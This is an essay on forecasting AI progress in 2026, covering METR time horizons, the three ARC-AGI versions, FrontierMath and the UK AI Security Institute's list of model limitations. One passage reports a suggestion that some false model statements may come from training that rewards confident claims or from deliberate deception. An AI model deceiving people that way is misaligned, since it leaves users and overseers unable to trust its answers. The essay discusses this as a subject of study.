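On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a study from two weeks earlier of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

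The researchers added tasks far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes the lengths of the new long tasks as estimates. Timing people on work that takes a week or more is expensive, so some estimation is hard to avoid. Any consistent error in estimating how long these tasks take directly affects the time horizons of the newest models.

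*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of frontier models was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

This allows a second check of the earlier trends, over a longer period. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 556 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

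| Doubling time | Models used in the fit | Forecast for Opus 4.6 | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 5.4 hours | 15 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 15 hours | 76 hours |
| Measured | | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The long-run trend was now too low by a factor of six. The 89-day trend was too high by a factor of about two, and this time it was a real forecast for most of the period. The errors are approximate because the tasks had changed between the measurements, but that change would not easily explain a factor of six.

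A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 or 2027 had therefore not appeared by November 2026, though the predicted period had not ended. There was also no sign of the levelling-off that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* had found highly plausible. Kwa and colleagues had predicted that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the new pace, models would reach that length in spring 2027.

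The results were much weaker on tasks that need judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Success on these tasks is hard to define, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train for them. Coding and mathematics are easier to train for because a program can check the answer at once. Choosing a research direction is an extreme case, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

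Models are improving at evaluation design. METR's staff rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If METR had recorded only whether a design was useful, the score would have been zero in both years, hiding the improvement. The ratings don't give a rate of improvement, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

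Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not involved, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The new results give forecasters a well-measured trend for tasks that software can check, but only the direction of change for other tasks.

### Unrealistic tasks and human timings

Before the update, Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He based part of his case on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software can score every METR task, the model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes do lasting damage.

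Kwa and colleagues had tried to test how much this objection to the kind of task matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

The test addresses only part of the objection, because software could score the outcome of even the messiest of these tasks. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out slower progress on the work software engineers do in their jobs. METR's later results on evaluation design support Witkin's doubts about the range of the tasks, but the progress in those results is some evidence against a permanent limit.

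Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues had only 286 successful attempts on the tasks longer than a minute, and most of the people they timed had gone to one of the world's top 100 universities. The choice of people clearly affects the level of the time horizon. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

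The effect on the trend depends on whether the recorded times are off by the same factor for all tasks. If the people METR timed always took ten times as long as an expert would, every horizon would be ten times too long and the doubling time would not change. If they were slower by a larger factor on longer tasks, the true doubling time would be longer. For example, if expert time grew as the 0.8 power of the recorded time, each doubling of the recorded horizon would be only 0.8 of a doubling in expert time, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to 259.

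There is some evidence that the choice of people matters in this way. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier tasks, which would make progress look faster.

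A different error could make METR's figures understate how fast the horizon has grown. About half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed, compared with 5% on the shortest tasks, and METR ignored the times of the failed attempts. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the recorded lengths of the long tasks are too short.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a separate problem with the trend. Many of the 14 decisive tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, skills that developers were already working hard to improve. Models might therefore improve faster on these tasks than on others, even if no developer cared about METR's results. The trend has continued on METR's new tasks, which makes it less likely that models had merely become good at the old ones. But developers also train models on long software tasks in general, so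 the concern remains.

### The 50% bar

Many people reacted with alarm to the result for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the graph covers only software and requires only 50% success, which is too low for most real uses. He also pointed out that a model can succeed half the time on even METR's longest tasks and still have plenty of room to improve when the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

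Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon, but the trend in the data from Kwa and colleagues was almost the same, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days. A horizon one-fifth as long is 2.3 doublings behind, or about 16 months at the old rate and a little over 8 months at the rate METR reported in November 2026.

The 50% and 80% horizons don't always move together. Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Its 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, about twice the usual ratio. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon would have seen a plateau for a few months, but Mythos Preview later reached about four hours at 80%.

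Marcus's point about unsolved tasks is a good reason to use the 80% horizon when the 50% horizon becomes unreliable. Horizons at much higher success rates are difficult to measure. Kwa and colleagues said they had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and at 99%, one faulty task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed.

Calculating the 99% horizon from the fitted curve doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of curve chosen. On the logistic curve with β at 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another possibility, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The same model's success rate would then halve with every ten hours of task length, and its 99% horizon would be almost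 9 minutes.

One objection to the time horizon is that its tasks are restricted to software. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended a version of the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. Reading analogue clocks is an extreme example. It takes a person seconds, but models still often failed at it when the software horizon was already 12 hours or more, so no single number could describe both abilities.

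### Success rates inside AI companies

By late 2026, forecasters could compare METR's results with records of what AI agents do inside the companies that build them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used such records to find that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools.

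Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons that he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. His estimates are roughly 6 hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and 9 hours, or 33 times OpenAI's. Both exceed the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows, which is 4 hours for Mythos Preview, so part of the gap depends on the rule continuing to hold beyond that length. The rule has some support at the 50% level. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to the working week that METR reported.

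Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the companies and METR measure human time differently. The company figures presumably describe researchers who already know the code, whereas METR timed outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long in its own comparison. Dividing Naam's ratios by those numbers leaves a two- to eightfold gap. Messier work could explain the rest, since Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messy tasks of the same length. Naam is therefore right about the level of METR's horizon, which is far longer than the assignments an AI company can safely hand to an agent.

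If the trend is right, an error in the level only makes a forecast too early or too late. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the rate METR reported in November. But Naam argues that the trend is wrong too, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for longer tasks over a slightly longer period. The last column of the table gives the 50% horizon, estimated by fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates.

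| Month in 2026 | Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 50 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 15 minutes |

By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks but faster than the seven months Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Extending the same two curves down to shorter tasks gives 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Two points are too few to determine a curve with confidence, but the result agrees with Naam's. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

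The choice of success rate therefore matters a great deal here, although it made little difference to the trend in METR's early data. Forecasters should expect rapid progress towards agents that sometimes complete a day's research, but they have much less reason to expect it towards agents whose work people can stop checking.

The tasks people choose to give the agents can also change from month to month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have assigned different tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate the progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned what agents do well and assigned more of it. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, though nobody needed those tasks done.

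Agents' success rates at OpenAI also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 29% when building environments for training and evaluating models and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the researchers credited people with most of the key ideas, though some who worked on the models' initial training said they had developed certain solutions with an agent.

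## Tests built to be beyond current models

METR estimates a time horizon from a mix of successes and failures, so it needs tasks that models can sometimes do. Other researchers build benchmarks on which current models score close to zero, either to keep the test useful for longer or to isolate an ability that models lack. People often take a low score on such a benchmark to mean that the ability is years away. Researchers have since tested later models on several of these benchmarks, and the results can be used to check that inference.

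### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be that objects fall down. Every puzzle has its own rule, so recalling similar questions from training should not help. Chollet wanted to show that AI systems could acquire a great deal of skill from training data and still fail to adapt to a simple problem they had never seen.

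For years the scores seemed to support him. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the puzzles. By early 2024 the best score had risen only to about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Even the 20% overstated the ability the test was meant to measure, because the winning program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Together, the 2020 entrants solved 49% of the puzzles, mostly by such searches, so about half of the test didn't require that ability.

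On 5 December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still described the benchmark as unbeaten, although that year's competition had raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. Later that month, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% on its medium setting.

The rise from 20% to 34% is about 0.18 logits a year. At that rate, the best score would have reached 88% around 2039, but it got there in less than a year. The scores come from slightly different sets of hidden puzzles, but that can't explain an error of 14 years.

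The forecast failed because the method changed. The best systems of 2024 adapted while they worked on a puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length. Chollet was right that more data and larger models would not be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models without this kind of adaptation still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. But the earlier scores did not show how soon developers would find what was missing.

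The second version came out in March 2025. It kept the format, but its puzzles required applying several rules together or working through a series of steps, each depending on the result of the last. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0%.

Chollet and colleagues treated scores below 5% as noise, and the order of the models suggests they were right. On version 1, o3 at its medium setting scored 53% and o3-mini scored 34.5%, but the two tied on version 2. The brute-force program from 2020 scored 1.6% on version 2, ahead of the reasoning model o1-pro at 0.9%. A forecaster could not even have told from the version 2 scores which system was closest to success.

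By February 2026 the best score was 84.6%, a gain of 5.2 logits in nine months. That is about 7 logits a year, compared with the 4 a year assumed in the earlier example of a logistic curve.

Some of the gain probably came from practice. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number codes for colours found in ARC-AGI files, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The Foundation suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and a developer can then train it on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles resembled the public ones, so training on millions of similar puzzles could prepare a model for the hidden ones without copying any of them.

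The third version, released in March 2026, therefore replaced the puzzles with 135 small games and made the hidden ones unlike the public ones. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can choose from a few actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

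| Version | What the solver must do | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a new rule from a few examples | 34% (early 2024) | 88% (December 2024) | Under a year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Combine several rules or steps | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |

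Among the three tests, those with lower starting scores had shorter waits, so a forecast that assumed lower scores meant longer waits would have put the tests in reverse order.

### What a score of 0.5% can hide

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the first results for version 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in a revision the following month, so the order at the bottom of the scale was again unreliable.

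The scoring rule also makes such figures hard to interpret. Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and a is the number the model used. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

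Two models with different abilities could both score 0.5%. One might complete only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a human. The other might complete the first level in one game out of 13, using as many actions as a human, and fail everywhere else.

A model can make substantial progress and still get a low score. If it completes three of the five levels in each game using twice as many actions as a human, its score is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10%. Scoring by the share of levels completed would give 60%.

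The Foundation chose this rule, with good reason, to penalise blind trial and error. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a search program that involves no training. It keeps a map of the positions it has visited and tries promising actions from each. On the preview version of the games, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on frontier language models. A test that counted only completed levels would have rewarded this. But because the rule squares inefficiency, it also pushes scores for early progress towards zero, which hides that progress from forecasters.

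OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring of 2026, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% about three months later. The newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line would put saturation at the end of the year. A logistic curve through the same two scores reaches 62% after another three months, around October. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

The match is partly luck, since the curve is based on two models from one company. No one could have drawn it in the spring, when the best score was 0.50% in March and OpenAI's new model scored slightly lower. No trend was visible until the first score clearly above the floor, and most of the rise came only two months later.

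### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* came out the same day as the model. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same hidden games.

The harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, the software condenses it, a step called compaction.

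| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

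OpenAI had raised the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff watched GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game from scratch at every move because the harness had discarded its earlier reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its past moves too. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

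OpenAI stood to benefit from this result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, so the 38.3% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.2% on the hidden set. But ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later confirmed that these settings matter a great deal.

An earlier experiment shows that equal scores of zero can have different causes. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write code to search its record of past moves. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. The first failure was one of elicitation, since the harness fixed it without any change to the model. The second needed either a different harness or a better model. A forecaster could not have distinguished the two failures from the scores without the harness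 alone.

The Foundation concluded instead that when people who have studied some of the games build the harness, the score reflects their ingenuity as well as the model's ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet later ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

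It is debatable whether the 99.9% measures what the designers intended. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, lists memory among the new abilities that the games would require, alongside exploration and planning. If a model is supposed to manage its own memory, 62.7% is the fairer figure, because the Provider Adapter does part of the test for it. But the memory software comes with the model, so 99.9% is fairer as a measure of what customers can do with the product. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

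Forecasters can use either series but should not mix them. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the common harness, the gain was 55 points instead of 92, which is still very fast progress for two months.

### Hard mathematics and hard exams

Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that benchmark, have a similar history to those on ARC-AGI, although ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people and Tier 4 problems are difficult even for professional mathematicians. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved,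 and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Those errors can't explain much of the low starting score. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5% of the tier would have solved only about 9% of the valid ones. The errors would have mattered far more at high scores, where faulty problems can keep every model below 100% and make progress appear to stop.

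Fodor's concern about an earlier jump on FrontierMath, that OpenAI had access to some of the solutions, may also apply to this one. Unlike a problem with no known solution, every Tier 4 problem has an answer that someone could have given the model, because software needs the answer to grade responses.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects, also started very low but rose more slowly. The exam's breadth may be one reason. A new training method that improves mathematical reasoning can help with every problem in FrontierMath, but it does little for a question that depends on an obscure fact. Faulty questions could also slow the rise. When models were failing nearly every question on both benchmarks, the similar scores did not indicate which would rise faster.

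### Counting the steps completed

Forecasters can learn more from a difficult test if it records how far each attempt gets. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. One model completed 16 steps on average, and a successor completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the institute had recorded only complete attacks, the earlier model would have appeared to have no ability, and its successor would have seemed to gain it suddenly. The step count showed in advance that models could do about half of the work. That warning is valuable for a dangerous ability because a developer needs time to prepare safeguards before a model can do the whole task.

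An average of 16 steps out of 32 doesn't show how close a model is to finishing. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that the first failure ends the attempt. A model that averages 16 steps passes each step about 95% of the time, and should complete all 32 in about 22% of its attempts. But a model that always passes the first 16 steps and can't do the 17th will also average 16, and it will never finish. Testers need to publish where the attempts stopped, as well as the average, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

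The successor's result is also imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, by the Wilson method. The result shows that the model can complete the simulation, but measuring how reliably it does so would take many more attempts.

The institute also estimates a doubling time for the length of cyber task that models can complete. It revised that estimate as new models came out, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) then found the newest ones ahead of the revised trend. Measuring partial progress gave the institute a trend to extend, which scores of zero could not have provided, but the forecast was still too low when the pace changed. METR's long-run trend also underestimated later models.

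### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, and people with strong records in forecasting contests, to predict AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts of MMLU scores made several years earlier were also too low.

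A straight line fitted to very low scores on a hard benchmark predicts much slower progress than a logistic curve does, so forecasters who use one can easily underestimate later models. But even a logistic curve is little help while scores are indistinguishable from zero.

A test's designers can also misjudge it. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It thought a model that could finish a game might still need many more actions than a person. On the Provider Adapter, however, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to binary: once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

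That pattern helps explain why scores rose so quickly. If models mostly either understand a game or don't, their average score depends on the share of games they understand, and there is little gradual improvement within each game from which to predict the rise.

### Whether a high score shows the missing ability

The defence of these benchmarks is that they identify in advance what models lack, so that people can recognise it when it arrives. ARC-AGI-1 has the best claim to have done this. Its scores hardly moved while developers made language models larger, then rose sharply when models began to reason at length. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* claims that no other benchmark at the time identified the change so precisely. The benchmark's makers are judging their own work, but models without such reasoning still score poorly, which supports the claim. A general capability index did not register the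 change as exceptional until the full release of o1.

The benchmark let people detect a new kind of model within weeks of its arrival, but they could not have used it to forecast that arrival a year earlier.

The main objection is that developers target famous tests. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and it scored nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with two other leading models. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined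 rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. A single game is also weak evidence, because Opus 4.8 might have been lucky. Still, a private test that few developers have heard of is the right kind of check, because a model that has gained a general ability to learn unfamiliar games should do better on both sets.

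The Foundation's own account of reasoning models strengthens the objection. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that these models do well where they have enough background knowledge and a program can check the answers, as in coding. A program can check the ARC-AGI games, but it can't check many of the situations they stand for, in which someone has to decide what is worth doing without being told. Scores on the benchmark may therefore rise well before the wider ability does.

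ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks.

Publishing a hard test also changes what it measures. The 2024 competition offered more than $1 million in prizes and drew 1,430 teams, and the best score rose more that year than in the previous four. The 2026 competition offers $2 million. Developers can make an impressive gain on a prominent benchmark where scores are near zero, so forecasters should expect those scores to rise sooner than equally low scores on a task nobody is working on.

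## A list of limitations and forecasts from existing abilities, checked against 2026

The designers of ARC-AGI built each version around an ability that models lacked. Forecasters can take a similar approach to AI as a whole by listing what models can't yet do and tracking progress on each item. They can also extrapolate from what models already do. Researchers published detailed work of both kinds before 2026, so it can be checked against that year's models.

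### How the UK institute made its list

Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *Understanding AI Trajectories* for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The report describes what AI systems lacked in September 2025 compared with systems that could automate most cognitive labour, and lists eight indicators of progress. It is based on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside AISI, and a workshop with AISI research staff. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in October 2025, presents the limitations under six headings.

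AISI mostly interviewed experts who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its shorthand for systems of this kind. It wanted to study obstacles to AGI in the fairly near future, and it warns that the list doesn't represent all expert opinion. People who expect scaling to work will tend to name weaknesses that scaling might remove, so their list should shrink faster than one from sceptics. But the obstacles they name are harder to dismiss as bias against the technology.

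A working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives a similar list based on information up to October 2025. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) includes continual learning, creativity, unfamiliar problems and reliability. It also includes physical tasks, which fall outside AISI's question. Jonas Sandbrink, who co-wrote the AISI report, is among the outside experts thanked in the paper, so the agreement between the two lists is weaker confirmation than it looks.

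| Limitation in September 2025 | Sign of progress AISI named | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to verify | Wins in judged competitions, such as essay prizes | Slightly reduced |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software | Greatly reduced in software |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests | Reduced in some digital work |
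| Reliability | Better scores on tests of false statements and long reasoning | Reduced unevenly |
| Adaptability | Better use of long contexts, and models that update themselves in real applications | Reduced within a task, little changed between tasks |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that prove correct, and AI papers in top journals | Overcome in parts of mathematics, but not in open-ended AI research |

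The evidence is most direct for original insight. The evidence for the other five comes mainly from tests that AISI did not name, so those verdicts are less certain.

### Long tasks, real work and learning on the job

In 2025 AISI judged that people still outperformed models on tasks longer than a few hours. METR had found that the length of task models could complete half the time, their time horizon, doubled every seven months. AISI extended this trend to predict a horizon of a month by 2030. On software tasks, the horizon METR measured had reached about a working week by November 2026 and was on course to reach a month in 2027. Models progressed less on tasks that are hard to verify, such as designing evaluations.

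AISI's examples of complex environments came from field tests. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. In AI Village, teams of agents received assignments such as raising money for a charity. Some of the best later evidence comes from OpenAI, where agents' success rate on staff tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. These tasks are real work, but the agents' own developers assign them and know them well. In August 2026, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, still listed poor robustness across environments and difficulty fitting AI into complex research projects as limitations.

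The evidence on reliability is mixed. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon grew much longer between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's agents hardly improved on short tasks. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum post from July, reports a 99% success rate for Mythos Preview on four-minute tasks. This figure may come from METR's fitted curve rather than a count of successes, because a logistic curve through the post's horizons of about 17 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% gives 98.8% at four minutes.

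The post also argues that a model can check its own work. If it makes a mistake 10% of the time, an equally accurate second pass should catch nine mistakes in ten and leave an error rate of 1%. This works only if the two passes fail independently. If the same misunderstanding causes the model to overlook half of its mistakes, the error rate falls only to 5%.

AISI suggests that some false statements could come from training that rewards confident claims, or even from deliberate deception, rather than from a lack of ability. If a model can detect its own uncertainty but still answers confidently, its training needs to reward different behavior, and a developer might be able to make that change without making the model more capable.

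AISI uses "adaptability" to mean learning on the job. Some of its experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. Developers could pursue this by making better use of the context window (the text a model can process at one time) or by finding ways for the model to change its own weights (the numbers it learned in training).

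Developers have made progress with context. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept and condensed its private reasoning. But according to *Current Limitations of LLMs*, condensing a record can garble data, drop important details or preserve a mistaken assumption that the model then struggles to question. Such a record also helps mainly with the current task, whereas an employee carries experience from one assignment to the next. *Quo Vadis?* cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in 2026 still named continual learning and more reliable long-term memory as research goals.

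### From recycled ideas to new mathematics

Most of the experts AISI interviewed agreed that models failed to produce original insights of scientific value. Agents built to write scientific papers generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones.

A mistaken claim by OpenAI that October seemed to confirm this. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, the company said a model had solved ten open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions.

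In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test that ruled out this mistake. They took ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI developers a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. OpenAI first claimed that an unreleased model had solved six, then withdrew one and said that at least five were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that confirming such proofs takes expert review. The test showed that a model could probably write research-level proofs, but not that it could discover something nobody knew, because the mathematicians already had solutions.

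A model did that by May. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the central conjecture on this question, and according to Mentat, Bloom is named as an author of a paper verifying the result.

On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results found by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, in subjects such as sphere packing, group theory and cryptography. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result for each problem in at least a decade. Three days later, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) noted that independent review was still pending. OpenAI had also published versions in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof step by step, which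 leaves reviewers to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems and that the results matter.

OpenAI hasn't said how often the model fails, and Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how many other problems it failed to solve. Willison also understood the cost to be under $2,000 per problem. But the announcement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives roughly $2,000 for all ten, or $200 each. If the model solved one in a hundred of the problems it tried, and failures cost as much as successes, each solution would have cost $20,000.

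One of AISI's signs of progress was a higher share of AI hypotheses that prove correct. The February test can measure that share because the mathematicians fixed the list in advance, but ten successes from an unknown number of attempts can't. If five of the ten proofs are right, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 24% to 76%.

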